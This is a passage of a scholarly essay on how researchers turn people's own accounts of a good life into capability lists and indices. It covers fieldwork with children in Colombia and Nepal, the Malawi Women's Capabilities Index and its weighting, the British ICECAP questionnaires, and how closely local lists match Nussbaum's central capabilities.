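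Their complaints about isolation contrast with the low rank of mobility in Florence. The community of Macedonia had no bridge between its two halves, and the school was across the river. A teenage girl said that some pupils had to be at the river by ten, often without lunch, and missed their lessons if the boat left without them. A boy near Lorica said that the ferry could take almost an hour when the river was low, and that patients sometimes died before reaching the hospital. In Bogotá, teenagers complained that few buses went north, where most of their neighbours worked.

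Part of the contrast must be because these children lived in places that were hard to leave, and part is probably due to the method. A child standing beside a river talks about a bridge. In Florence, the same child might have said that children should be able to get to school, and an interviewer could reasonably have counted that under education. Mobility may matter to many children mainly as part of something else, and if so, counting how often they name it will understate its importance.

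The subjects the children raised were also connected. Several participants wanted parks, while others had parks nearby but were afraid of the robbers and drug users in them. In Quibdó, teenagers took the researchers to places where children had been attacked. Another playground there would do little for children's leisure unless somebody also made it safe. A child near Lorica asked for a father who was more loving and played with his children. Children in all four places talked about love and affection, much as the delegates in Florence had.

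Safety became a dimension of the finished index, as did free time and recreation, but affection has no heading of its own. García and colleagues wanted only deprivations that are failures in themselves, such as chronic malnutrition, or that directly cause such failures. They left out geographical isolation because they thought it harmed people indirectly, by keeping them from services. This rule is coherent, but it excluded a problem that the children had described in detail, and the effects they gave as examples, missed lessons and late arrivals at hospital, were almost direct.

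### Ratings from schoolchildren in Nepal

Researchers at Kathmandu University recently asked pupils similar questions in Bhojpur, a remote, hilly district in eastern Nepal. In *Exploring Children's Understanding of Well-being Through the Capability Approach* (Karki, 2025), 56 pupils from five schools, most aged 10 to 13, filled in a booklet with 21 headings. They rated the importance of each to their well-being from 1 to 10, then wrote what it meant to them in daily life. In group discussions afterwards, they could ask about unclear terms and suggest anything missing.

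Love and care, education, and respect scored highest. The first two had also scored highest in Florence, among a very different group of children, and this is the most consistent result in these studies. Leisure, personal autonomy and mobility scored low, and mental well-being and freedom from exploitation scored lowest. But the differences between headings were slight. Karki describes the chart of average scores as nearly circular, which means that the pupils rated almost everything highly.

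Boys gave somewhat higher ratings to education, participation and respect, and girls to aspirations, shelter and control over their time. Karki suggests that girls may value control over their time because others restrict it. She interprets the low scores for mobility and leisure as a sign that strict families and schools leave children little room for either. Both explanations are possible, but together they imply that restriction could either raise or lower a rating. If restriction does lower some ratings, those ratings reflect adaptive preferences and are a poor guide for a school.

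Pupils may not have understood some of the headings. They rated "freedom from economic and non-economic exploitation" before the discussion in which they could ask what it meant. A high score for "gender equality and social inclusion curriculum" is also hard to interpret, because the project that supported the research was promoting both in schools. The written examples are more informative than the scores. Pupils often mentioned cleanliness, which was not one of the 21 headings, and a researcher who kept only the scores could easily miss it.

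A larger survey in the same district, by Thapa and Basnet (2026), covered 380 pupils in grades 1 to 10 at 13 schools. The researchers had used earlier focus groups with local children to select and adapt 16 headings. Thapa and Karki, in *Children's Perspectives on Valued Well-Being Capabilities*, report that boys and girls in these schools agreed on some priorities and differed on others. Much of the final wording is still close to Nussbaum's. Participation, for instance, means being able to take part in the political choices that govern one's life, which would probably be hard for a first-grader to rate.

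Thapa and Basnet asked plainer questions about the practical side of school life. Pupils scored 28 resources, such as textbooks, drinking water, toilets and free time, from 1 to 5 on availability, satisfaction and importance. This is clearer than asking how important an opportunity has been in a child's own life, as the Florence interviewers did, because a pupil can say separately that she has no library and that she would like one.

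In every area, the pupils rated importance above availability and satisfaction. Facilities for disabled pupils scored lowest on both availability and satisfaction. Pupils from historically marginalised castes and ethnic groups reported about the same availability as others but less satisfaction in many areas. Counting the school's resources would not have shown this difference, which probably lies in how other people treat these pupils when they use what the school provides.

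The areas that these pupils valued highly but found lacking included mental well-being and autonomy, which had scored low in the 56 pupils' booklets. The two samples differed in age and school, but the questions also differed. Thapa and Basnet represented mental well-being by a procedure for making complaints, and autonomy by free time. A 12-year-old may have a firm opinion about whether anybody at school will listen to her complaints, even if she has none about "mental well-being".

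## Turning what people said into a list that can be measured

In late 2009, women in the Mchinji district of Malawi met in groups to discuss what makes a good life. By March 2010, two interviewers were visiting households there with a questionnaire covering 72 variables. In between, researchers transcribed, translated, sorted and merged the women's remarks and turned them into questions, losing something at each step.

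Greco (2013), in *Assessing Women's Quality of Life in Rural Malawi*, explains why the researchers wanted such a questionnaire. The MaiMwana Project had organised village groups where women worked on problems affecting pregnancy and newborn babies. In a trial, the groups cut maternal deaths by an estimated 74 per cent and newborn deaths by an estimated 41 per cent. Greco also expected benefits that death rates would not measure, such as knowledge and confidence.

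### The discussions in Mchinji

Greco's team held fifteen discussions, three of them pilots, each with 10 to 12 women who had a baby less than a year old. Of the 129 women in the main groups, 91 per cent were married, 64 per cent said they could read, and 90 per cent lived under a thatched roof.

The moderator first asked the women how they would judge a good tomato (by its size, colour or firmness, say) and what helped it to grow, then asked the same about a good life. The comparison made an abstract question easier, but it may also have steered the answers, because a tomato is good for whoever eats it. In one group, the first answers described a person others would approve of, someone merciful and of good conduct.

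When a woman mentioned a decent house, the moderator asked what made it decent and why it mattered. These follow-up questions largely answer Robeyns's complaint that Clark's respondents named commodities. At the end, each group agreed on its own list of 8 to 13 dimensions and gave each one up to ten beans to show how important it was.

### Translating, coding and merging

The team translated the transcripts word for word, and an outside researcher checked the English. Some words still had no good English equivalent. *Ufulu* means both freedom and right, so an English-speaking coder has to guess whether a woman who wants *ufulu* is describing something she would enjoy or something others owe her. *Mtendere* is close to "peace of mind" but also suggests serenity and freedom from worry. The researchers kept *mtendere* in Chichewa when they drafted the questionnaire.

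Greco, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues (2015), in *What is a good life?*, describe five stages of coding. The researcher read the transcripts several times, identified the main themes, and wrote codes beside the text. She then copied passages into a spreadsheet under the themes, shortening or rewording some of them, and finally redefined the themes and linked them to one another. The groups' separate lists became six dimensions. Greco, Skordis-Worrall and Mills (2018), in *Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Women's Capabilities Index*, give the version used in the survey:

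| Dimension | What it includes | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Physical strength | Doing physical work; having enough food; avoiding disease; spacing births | 9 |
| Inner well-being | Peace of mind; control over personal matters; freedom from oppression; living without shame; knowledge | 11 |
| Household well-being | Freedom from domestic violence; control over money; a decent house; children's education; caring for the family | 13 |
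| Community relations | Reaching services; feeling safe in the village; joining groups; avoiding exclusion; being respected | 21 |
| Economic security | Help in hard times; land; other assets; business opportunities; coping with a crisis | 16 |
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life; being happy | 2 |

Merging puts each item under one heading even if it belongs under several. The women valued spacing births because it lets a mother's body recover and because a family short of food has fewer children to feed, but Greco put it only under physical strength. She put domestic violence under household well-being, although it also injures the woman. If a programme persuaded men to stop beating their wives, the score for household well-being would rise, but the score for physical strength might not change.

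One item on the 2015 list, good conduct (*khalidwe* in Chichewa), is missing from the survey's list. It means behaving virtuously and within social norms. One woman said it was "more important than being healthy", because a brute is good for nothing even if he has food and peace. Perhaps the researchers thought it pointless to ask people whether they behave well. The survey's questions about respect and admiration cover part of the idea, but neighbours may admire a woman for her cattle rather than her conduct. The survey's list still has 26 items because land, previously one of the assets, gained its own entry.

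Greco writes that "no external value judgment was introduced" in developing the index. This seems too strong. She added no topic of her own to the women's lists, but someone had to decide to group violence with housing and to drop good conduct.

### Checking the coder

Another coder might have grouped the same remarks differently. The usual check is to have two people code the same statements independently and compare the results. The percentage of statements on which they agree can be misleading if a theme is rare. Suppose two coders read 200 statements and each marks 20 as being about control over one's life, but only 10 of these are the same. They also agree that 170 statements are about something else, so their overall agreement is 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent, even though each left out half of the statements the other marked.

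Much of this agreement would occur by chance. If each coder marked a tenth of the statements at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent of them. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders actually filled:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Greco later used kappa to compare versions of her index, and treated values below 0.5 as poor agreement. By that standard, the coders' agreement on this theme is poor, even though they agree 90 per cent of the time.

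The same check works when one coder is a language model and the other is a human. Researchers should report kappa separately for each theme, since a model could match the human on food and housing but miss most remarks about shame. A high kappa shows only that the two coders applied the categories alike. If both read *ufulu* as "freedom" in the English transcript, they will agree but may both be wrong about what the woman meant. Only the women or others who speak the language can correct that mistake.

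### One statement on its way to the questionnaire

The headings let readers follow a single remark through the whole process. A woman in one of the groups explained why independence matters. She said of an independent person that "when sick she doesn't wait for someone to tell her what to do", and added that husbands sometimes neglect a wife who is suffering.

1. Greco coded the remark as control over personal matters, together with remarks about visiting relatives or attending a funeral without a partner's consent.
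2. She placed control over personal matters under inner well-being.
3. The researchers chose three variables to represent it: control over daily activities, permission to go to a funeral, and permission to go to the clinic.
4. The clinic question asked whether a woman needs permission to go there if she or her children are ill.
5. When the team tested the question, one woman answered that she does not have to wait for her husband and can just go.

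Her answer is very close to the original remark, so the question seems to have kept the remark's main point. But it leaves out the husband's neglect. If a man lets his wife go to the clinic but doesn't care whether she gets there, the question would still record her as free.

Lack of permission is only one of the things that can keep a woman from a clinic. *Applications of the Capability Approach in the Health Field* (Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in Burkina Faso that covered permission along with money, distance, transport, knowing where to go, not wanting to go alone, and the possible lack of a female health worker. The Malawi survey has a separate question about how easy the health centre is to reach, but the answer counts under community relations. To find out whether a particular woman could see a nurse, a reader would have to combine answers from different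 parts of the index.

The question also assumes that deciding alone is better. *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation* (2024) reports interviews in Tanzania and Malawi in which people valued making decisions with others as much as deciding alone. A 58-year-old Malawian woman said she and her husband had agreed to plant groundnuts because they could not afford to grow maize. Some women in Mchinji praised households that decide together how to spend money. A wife who routinely discusses clinic visits with her husband might say that she needs his permission, and get a lower score because of a habit she values.

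### Testing the wording

The researchers borrowed some of their questions. They adapted some health questions from an existing survey and took questions on women's empowerment and domestic violence from Oxford University and the World Bank. Borrowing questions saves time, and other researchers have already tried them out. But it can lead researchers to replace a respondent's idea with a different one because a question for it already exists.

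To catch such problems, Greco's team asked twelve women what they would add to or delete from a draft, and then revised the questionnaire daily during a two-week pilot. Finally, they interviewed twenty women who either thought aloud while answering or repeated each question in their own words. One woman evidently understood the question about whether she could express her feelings freely, since she rephrased it as whether she could "put out what I have in my throat".

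Several other questions failed the test:

| Draft question | What went wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|
| How safe do you feel walking alone in your village at night? | Respondents thought it was about prostitution, because only sex workers walk about at night | Asked about walking "when it is getting dark" |
| Do you know if your husband has affairs? | It suggested that the interviewer knew he did | Asked whether he has affairs |
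| How safe do you feel in your community? | Some thought of a nearby hospital, and one thought of food | Dropped |
| Are there any groups or associations in your village? | People thought of charities | Gave women's groups and farmers' groups as examples |

A researcher working only from the English draft would probably have missed all four. The team also shortened the period that some questions covered from four weeks to one, because women found it hard to remember further back.

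These interviews showed how the women understood the questions, but they were a weaker check on the list itself. Each group had agreed on a list at the end of its discussion, and Greco later merged the lists. A woman could understand every question and still think they left out something her group cared about, and the twenty women who tested the final draft had no particular reason to know what the groups had said.

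For the survey, the team interviewed 258 women, for 48 minutes on average. Greco and colleagues then checked whether the scores were related to health, education, wealth and other characteristics in the ways they expected, and most of their predictions held. However, one prediction changed between publications. In her thesis, Greco predicted that married women would score lower on household well-being, partly because of drunken and violent husbands. In the 2018 article, the prediction is that they would score higher, because they have better housing and their children are more likely to go to school. Both arguments are reasonable, so this test is weak evidence that the index works, whichever way the result came out.

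### Five questions instead of 72 variables

Health economists in Britain shortened their lists much further. Their ICECAP questionnaires measure capabilities to judge health and social care. Coast, Peters and colleagues (2008), in *An assessment of the construct validity of the descriptive system*, report that the version for older people came from in-depth interviews with 40 older people. This version has five attributes: attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control.

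A version for all adults followed. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, researchers interviewed 36 members of the public about what was important in their lives, and then held 18 interviews to find suitable wording. (Greco gives the second number as 25.) They again arrived at five attributes, which *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* explains as follows:

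| Attribute | Wording | What the people interviewed had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Settled and secure | Continuity in friends, work and location |
| Attachment | Love, friendship and support | Love, support and social contact |
| Autonomy | Independent | Being one's own person and not a burden on others |
| Achievement | Achieve and progress | Moving forward and reaching one's goals |
| Enjoyment | Enjoyment and pleasure | Everyday enjoyment |

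Each attribute has one question with four possible answers, ranging from being unable to have it to having it fully. The answers begin with phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have", so people report what they could do and not only what they do.

Five questions fit easily into a clinical trial, unlike a 48-minute interview, but they record less detail. A man who has lost his job and a man whose friends have moved away may both say that they feel less settled, and nobody could tell from their scores which had happened. The woman from Mchinji who wanted to see a nurse without waiting for instructions would report low autonomy, and so would a woman who cannot control any money.

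The British researchers kept the list short mainly by separating what people value for its own sake from what helps them to get it. In *Developing attributes for a generic quality of life measure for older people*, Grewal, Lewis and colleagues (2006) set out to describe quality of life itself, not health or other influences on it. The adult version also leaves out health and income. Interviewees often talked about poor health, but the researchers treated it as something that limits the five attributes. A knee operation that relieves a patient's pain therefore raises her score only if she also becomes, say, more independent or better able to enjoy herself.

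The British method separates ends from means, which avoids counting one misfortune several times. In the Malawi index, a woman who falls ill loses points for physical strength, and may lose more for economic security and happiness because she can't work. Greco and colleagues found it impossible to separate ends from means there. The women valued strength largely because it let them farm, and one said that being respected is good "because one gets help". But somebody who simply wants to be free of pain may reasonably object to the British method treating that as just a means to enjoyment.

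What people take for granted also affects a short list. Food does not appear in either British questionnaire, and Greco and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people in rich countries assume they will have it. Poor people may take things for granted too. *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation* reports that in interviews in Tanzania and Malawi, people talked a great deal about financial security but mentioned basic needs mainly when the interviewer prompted them. The researchers kept basic needs and health on their list.

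Using a finished questionnaire in another country adds another translation step. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* used a Chinese version of the adult questionnaire in which "kindness" replaced "love/friendship". A lonely parent with kind neighbours might answer the two versions quite differently. The study also scored the Chinese parents' answers with weights from the British public, because there were none for China.

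### Letting the community name the categories

In Malawi and Britain, researchers chose the final headings. Mandy Yap and Eunice Yu gave the community a larger part in this work in their research with the Yawuru, the traditional owners of the country around Broome in Western Australia. Yu is Yawuru. They used interviews and group discussions to develop a survey with the community and organised it around *mabu liyan*, a Yawuru expression for a good inner feeling that depends on a person's relations with family, community and country.

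Greco's team treated *mtendere* differently, listing it as one item under the English heading of inner well-being and putting friends and neighbours under another heading. That division would make little sense for *liyan*, because a person whose ties to family and country have broken can't have good *liyan* on her own. Coding the word as "mental health" would misrepresent it. A government comparing regions will find a survey built around *liyan* harder to match with its other statistics, but a community that wants to set its own priorities may not mind much.

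### How much each item counts

To give each woman a single score, a researcher also has to decide how much each dimension counts. *Setting the Weights* (Greco, 2016) compares four methods on the Malawi data. The first gives all six dimensions the same weight. The second uses the beans from the group discussions, and the third uses how the women in the survey ranked the dimensions. The fourth calculates weights from statistical patterns in the answers, without asking anyone which dimensions matter most.

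| Dimension | Equal weights | Weights from beans | Weights from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical strength | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Inner well-being | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Household well-being | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Community relations | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Economic security | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Happiness | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The bean weights add up to 5.42 rather than 1, so the total has to be divided by 5.42. The weights are almost equal after this division. Groups were allowed to give ten beans to every dimension, and some of them did.

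The weights from the ranking differ much more, but much of this difference comes from the formula. It gives the top dimension six points, the next one five, and so on down to one, then divides each score by the total of 21. Physical strength therefore gets 6/21, or 0.29, and happiness 1/21, or 0.05. The women decided only the order, so if they had thought happiness nearly as important as strength but still put it last, the formula would have given it the same small weight.

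Two imaginary women show how the choice can matter. Esther is cheerful but often ill, and scores 0.5 for physical strength and 0.9 for happiness. Grace is strong but less happy, and scores 0.8 for physical strength and 0.5 for happiness. Both score 0.7 on the other four dimensions.

| Method | Esther | Grace | Who is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.683 | Esther |
| Beans | 0.697 | 0.685 | Esther |
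| Ranking | 0.652 | 0.719 | Grace |

With equal weights, Esther's lead of 0.4 in happiness outweighs Grace's lead of 0.3 in strength. The ranking gives strength six times the weight of happiness, so Grace scores higher overall. A programme that could help only one of them would choose Grace under the first two methods and Esther under the third.

Greco divided the women in the real data into five equal groups, from worst off to best off. Replacing equal weights with the bean weights moved nobody to a different group, but using the ranking moved 27 per cent of the women and using the statistical weights moved 45 per cent.

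Greco prefers the beans, because the women decided how to allocate them through discussion, and advises against the ranking, which respondents found difficult. Discussion is a real advantage, but the beans, like Clark and Qizilbash's closed questions, let people call everything essential. The women may have found ranking difficult because it made them choose. Giving each group a fixed number of beans to divide would have combined discussion with choice. Greco also suggests equal weights as a simpler substitute, since they gave nearly the same results as the beans, but the results might have differed more if the number of beans had been limited.

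Greco used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of answers that varies most from woman to woman. That combination explained only 8.3 per cent of the variation, and it gave permission to go to the clinic a weight of −0.08. If a higher score on that question means more freedom, as it appears to, needing nobody's permission lowered a woman's overall score. One possible reason is that widows and divorced women answer to no husband but also own less. Whatever the reason, the woman who wanted to go to the clinic without waiting is unlikely to have agreed that this freedom made her life worse.

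Weighting the dimensions equally gives the questions unequal weights. Happiness has two questions, so each counts for a twelfth of the index. The clinic question is one of three under one of the five parts of inner well-being, so it counts for 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/3, or a ninetieth, if the answers within each part are averaged. One question about happiness therefore counts seven and a half times as much as the clinic question. That ratio, which nobody in Mchinji chose, results from how Greco merged the women's lists and how many questions the team then wrote for each part.

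The weights in the British questionnaires come from a choice experiment called best-worst scaling. A respondent reads a description of a life, with a level for each of the five attributes, and picks the best and the worst thing about it. Researchers use many such answers to estimate a value for every level of every attribute, so some improvements can count for more than others. Suppose the four levels of both autonomy and enjoyment are worth 0, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.20 (invented figures). Ann has full autonomy and no enjoyment, while Ben has the second-lowest level of each. If every step up were worth the same, Ann would be ahead, with three steps to Ben's two. With these values, she scores 0.20 and he scores 0.24, because the step up from the lowest level adds the most.

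Joanna Coast, who helped develop the questionnaires, argues that picking the best and worst features is a value judgement rather than a choice, because respondents do not have to give up one thing for another. The economist Richard Cookson objects that the method is closer to economists' usual ways of measuring preferences than to the capability approach. If he is right, adaptive preferences could distort the weights even when the list is sound. Respondents also answer alone, so they do not hear the reasons Sen wants people to exchange.

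Whose weights a researcher uses also matters. Mitchell and colleagues describe an American study of poverty among people with psychiatric disorders. Two focus groups each ranked seven capabilities, one made up of people who had lived with such disorders and the other of care providers and researchers. The results changed depending on which group's ranking was used and which formula turned it into weights.

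A researcher can avoid weights by publishing each dimension separately. *Outcomes in Economic Evaluations of Public Health Interventions* suggests doing this with the Malawi list to track progress. Anyone could then see that Esther is happier and Grace stronger. They could also see when a programme improved one part of life but damaged another, which *What is wellbeing for rural South African women?* warns a single measure may hide. But a ministry that could fund only one of two programmes would still have to decide which improvement was worth more, and it might not tell anyone what weights it had used.

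## How closely local lists match Nussbaum's central list

One way to test Nussbaum's list is to ask people who have never read her what they value. If women in Malawi, children from many countries and poor South Africans all name roughly her ten capabilities, the list looks less like one philosopher's opinion, though their agreement might not be enough to justify it.

### Comparing the lists item by item

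The comparison has to run in both directions, since a local list could include all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities and twenty others that she leaves out. Starting from her list, there are five possible results for each central item:

- Present: one local item means about the same.
- Split: several local items cover it between them.
- Merged: one local item covers it together with another central item.
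- In part: the local list covers only some of it.
- Absent: no local item comes close.

A local list can split or merge Nussbaum's items and still agree with hers. She puts food and shelter under bodily health, for example, and a community that lists them separately values the same things. If a local list leaves out one of her items, the community may disagree with her about it, or people may have taken it for granted.

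The table uses the 12 items that passed the 95 per cent rule in the 2001 South African survey, the 14 headings from Florence and the 26 items behind the Malawi questionnaire. The last row lists the local items with no close match among Nussbaum's ten.

| Central item | South Africa | Florence | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Present: survival | Merged: life and physical health | Absent |
| Bodily health | Split: nutrition; clean water; housing; health; health care | Merged: life and physical health, with shelter separate | Split: enough food; avoiding disease; spacing births; a decent house |
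| Bodily integrity | In part: safety | In part: bodily integrity and safety; mobility | Split: freedom from domestic violence; safety in the village; control over personal matters; spacing births |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Split: education; religion; freedom | Split: education; information; religion and identity | In part: knowledge |
| Emotions | Absent | Split: love and care; mental well-being | In part: peace of mind; caring for the family |
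| Practical reason | In part: freedom | In part: time autonomy | In part: control over personal matters; freedom from oppression |
| Affiliation | In part: self-worth and respect | Split: social relations; respect | Split: joining groups; avoiding exclusion; being respected; living without shame |
| Other species | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Play | Absent | Present: leisure activities | Absent |
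| Control over one's environment | In part: jobs | In part: participation | In part: land; other assets; business opportunities; control over money |
| Local items with no close match | None | Freedom from exploitation | Doing physical work; children's education; reaching services; help in hard times; coping with a crisis; satisfaction with life; being happy |

The local lists match the central list in 23 of 30 cases (77 per cent) if every result except "absent" counts as a match, but in only 12 (40 per cent) if a local list must cover an item more or less completely. Some placements are debatable. For example, another reader might put the Malawian items on happiness under emotions.

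The South African column depends heavily on the 95 per cent rule. With a threshold of 90 per cent, family and friends would have passed, completing the match with affiliation. Happiness would also have passed, covering part of emotions. Leisure, at 86.8 per cent, would still have failed.

The most surprising gap is that the Malawi list leaves out life itself, with no item for surviving or living to old age. The women there had young babies and lived with a real risk of losing them, so they can hardly have thought survival unimportant. When asked what makes a good life, people may take being alive for granted and not think to mention it.

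### What the researchers concluded

Clark gives the most direct assessment of Nussbaum's list in these studies. He called the vision his South African respondents shared "not fundamentally at odds with most of the capabilities" that she and Sen propose. In his later article on Sen, he wrote that most people would probably endorse most, but not all, of these capabilities. He inferred this from what people told his interviewers, who did not ask them to vote on Nussbaum's list.

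Clark is more critical of what such theories leave out. He argues that most need fuller accounts of the practical side of survival and development in poor countries, the psychology of well-being, and some of the "better things" in life, such as recreation.

His point about practical survival has the most support. Material needs dominated the free answers in the 2001 survey, but food, shelter, work and property make up only a small part of Nussbaum's list.

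Clark makes a similar complaint in a later article, where he finds that most lists of educational capabilities cover too little of the skills and information people need for everyday life. He cites a remark by the South African researchers Francis Wilson and Mamphela Ramphele that literacy is not much help to a city-dweller who has to milk a cow. Nussbaum could reply that water, money and milking are means, and that she leaves such details to each country. That reply is adequate for someone writing a constitution, but someone designing a poverty survey still has to decide whether to ask about details such as taps.

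The point about psychology is only partly fair to Nussbaum, because her list has a separate item for emotions. But that item is mainly about forming attachments and living without overwhelming fear, while people in these studies also spoke of relaxation, pride and peace of mind. *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation* quotes a 45-year-old Tanzanian woman who said that she was in good physical health, "but there is stress because of how life is going". Nussbaum's item would cover her stress only if it amounted to overwhelming fear.

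The complaint about recreation hardly applies to Nussbaum, since she includes play, and the fieldwork gives it mixed support. Clark's respondents said a lot about sport and television when interviewers raised them, and a third of the Florence delegates named leisure without prompting. But play is missing from the Malawi and South African lists. Many people seem to value recreation without considering it essential.

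Biggeri and colleagues warn in a note that the common view they found among the children in Florence should not be "overvalued" and needs further empirical work. This common view also doesn't show independent agreement with Nussbaum's list, because Biggeri drew the headings partly from it.

The interviews in Tanzania and Malawi behind *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation* provide another local list, from 68 adults in towns and villages. It has eight attributes, which its developers compared with Greco's list and with the British questionnaires, but not with Nussbaum's ten. Most of the eight have a counterpart on the central list:

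| Attribute in Tanzania and Malawi | Nearest central item |
|---|---|
| Financial security | No close match |
| Basic needs | Bodily health |
| Achievement and personal development | No close match |
| Attachment, love and friendship | Emotions; affiliation |
| Participation in community activities | Affiliation |
| Faith and spirituality | Senses, imagination and thought, for worship |
| Health | Bodily health |
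| Making decisions without unwanted interference | Practical reason |

Other species, play and political participation are missing here too. Six of the eight attributes match, but that count makes the two lists look closer than they are, because financial security, one of the unmatched attributes, was the dominant theme of the interviews.

### Nussbaum's list in the squatter settlements of Istanbul

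Uyan-Semerci (2007), in *A Relational Account of Nussbaum's List of Capabilities*, used Nussbaum's central list in fieldwork with women who had migrated to Istanbul and lived in its squatter settlements. She went through the list considering the women's existing, stated and desired capabilities, which can differ. For example, a woman may say that she is free to take a job when her family would stop her, or she may want an education she never had. A study that recorded only what people have, or only what they say they want, would miss these differences.

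She challenges Nussbaum's claim that the list could win an "overlapping consensus". The term comes from Rawls and means that people with very different religious and philosophical beliefs accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A devout Muslim could support freedom of worship because faith must be sincere, and an atheist could support it because the state should leave people alone.

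Uyan-Semerci questions whether people can separate political matters from the rest of life in this way, particularly where religion and family are involved. Suppose a woman believes her faith makes her husband the head of the household. For her, a right to seek work on equal terms with men is also a claim about her marriage, so she may not be able to accept it as a purely political principle. Uyan-Semerci argues that the capability approach must redefine what counts as political to deal with such cases.

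She also challenges the idea of "autonomous agency" and argues that capabilities depend on relations with other people. Evidence from elsewhere supports her. *The good life in rural and urban Senegal* reports that a focus group of women aged 45 to 55 in a rural area described a good life as being healthy, having a healthy family, and being able to pay for food, prescriptions and the children's schooling. The Yawuru idea of *liyan* and the joint decisions that people valued in Tanzania and Malawi also support her argument.

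In a table of matches, the Senegalese women's answer would count as bodily health, even though Nussbaum's item concerns one person's health and the women were describing a household's.

There is still good reason to count individuals, because a household can prosper while one of its members goes without. In *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation*, some married women described how hard life was when a husband drank and spent the household's income on himself. A researcher who recorded only how the family was doing would overlook these wives. The researcher could instead interview each woman separately and ask about her children's health as one of the things she values.

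### Reviews of many studies

*Conceptualisations of wellbeing and quality of life* (Sollis, Yap and colleagues, 2022) reviews 130 studies that asked people what well-being means to them, so it is better evidence of how widely people agree than a handful of studies would be. The studies came from every region of the world and covered every stage of life. The reviewers sorted the answers into 30 broad areas and found some similarities between populations. But they put more emphasis on the diversity of the answers, and found differences of detail within every group.

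This seems to conflict with Clark's shared vision, but part of the difference comes from how many headings a list has. One woman in Tanzania loved singing in church, and a young man in Malawi valued joining his neighbours to fill potholes in the road. Their answers match under Nussbaum's heading of affiliation, but differ if a list separates worship from community work. Both descriptions are accurate. A constitution can protect both activities through freedom of association, while a village council with a small budget needs to know which one people would rather support.

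The range of answers also depends on where people live. In the Senegalese study, every rural focus group agreed on two essentials, good health and the means to provide for oneself and one's family, while answers in the capital, Dakar, varied much more. Researchers who visited only one village could therefore find near-perfect agreement on a couple of central items and hear little about the rest.

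A review's results also depend on the methods of the studies it covers. If many of them showed people a prepared list, a theme will appear often partly because researchers kept asking about it. A tally would be better evidence of what people value if it separated the themes they named from those they merely accepted.

The more recent review by Hall, Davidson and Gale (2025), *How do Concepts and Measures of Children's Well-being Outcomes Align with Perspectives*, compares the outcomes that researchers and services measure with the perspectives of children who have lived in alternative care, which includes foster families and residential homes. It finds that outcomes defined by adults leave gaps. This shows that a list can look complete to the adults who wrote it and still miss things that matter to the children, though the review did not test Nussbaum's list. Hall and colleagues also report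 that clear definitions are often missing and that it is uncertain which domain an indicator belongs to. This makes it harder to count matches between lists, because the count depends on where each item is placed.

### What people seldom mention and what they add

Living in relation to animals, plants and nature is missing from every list in the table and from the eight attributes in Tanzania and Malawi, even though many of the people behind these lists farmed or kept animals. They tended to speak of animals as property. A 53-year-old Tanzanian man, for instance, said that a good life meant having "resources like livestock". A coder would reasonably put this remark under financial security, so the comparison would not show that he had mentioned animals.

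Some people may still value nature for its own sake. The Yawuru survey gives relations with country a central place. *A more equitable approach* cites work on the Maasai of northern Tanzania that links their sense of security to land more than to money. But the fieldwork gives little support to the idea that people everywhere will put other species among the ten most important things in life.

People also seldom mention political participation. Few of the Florence delegates named participation and information without prompting. Even that probably overstates their interest in politics, because the heading also covered social life and access to information. Children who were not activists would presumably have mentioned it even less. Biggeri and colleagues found that 17.6 per cent of delegates aged 15 to 17 named something under this heading, compared with 5.6 per cent of younger delegates.

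In the 2001 South African survey, seven years after the end of apartheid, only a handful of people named freedom when asked for four bare necessities. The Malawi list covers groups, services and respect in the village but has no item for voting or influencing the government. Some of the activities people value may still be political in a broad sense. A villager who helps repair a road is taking part in public decisions and public work, even if no official is involved, and a researcher who looks only for elections will miss this.

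Several things people valued recur in the fieldwork but have no clear place on the central list. The most common is economic security. South Africans often named money without prompting, the women in Malawi made economic security a separate dimension, and the rural groups in Senegal all wanted the means to provide for their families. Nussbaum's right to hold property and seek work covers only part of this. A woman may own a field and be free to work, and still have nothing to fall back on if the harvest fails. In *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation*, people valued savings partly because having them reduced this uncertainty.

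Providing for other people is another recurring theme. The women in Malawi listed caring for the family and educating their children. A 35-year-old father in rural Tanzania said he could not be happy without an income because his children needed exercise books, uniforms and food. Nussbaum's items on emotions and affiliation cover loving one's children and caring about others, but not having the means to provide for them. Robeyns's heading for unpaid care comes closer, though it is more about looking after people than paying for what they need.

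Being a good person may be the most interesting omission from Nussbaum's list. The women in Malawi valued *khalidwe*, or good conduct, though it later dropped out of the survey. In Tanzania and Malawi, parents took pride in children who behaved well, and some people described a good life as a matter of godliness. Nussbaum's list is about what people can choose to do, so a society could provide all ten capabilities to somebody who behaves badly. She has a good reason to leave virtue out, since a government that graded its citizens' characters would be oppressive. But her list cannot fully represent the views of people who describe a good life as a godly one, because they are answering a different question from hers.

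### How much of the match is real

Broad headings can cover almost any answer. Alkire points out that a single dimension may contain more than one capability, and Nussbaum deliberately words her items generally. If a South African respondent enjoys a cold Coca-Cola with friends, a coder could put it under play, affiliation or bodily health. A coder could put the Tanzanian man's worry about exercise books under emotions, because he fears for his children. Someone who interprets the headings loosely enough could even fit economic security into the central list.

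*A more equitable approach to economic evaluation* has the same problem in its comparison with Greco's list. It links Greco's heading of inner well-being most closely to faith and spirituality and to achievement, but none of the five parts of inner well-being in Greco's survey mentions faith. Prayer may well bring peace of mind, but almost any two headings would match if such indirect links counted.

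Matching the same local list to a rival of Nussbaum's is a simple check. Take the seven headings that Alkire used in Pakistan. The Malawi list covers at least part of five:

- Life, health and security
- Knowledge
- Work and play, for work
- Inner peace
- Empowerment

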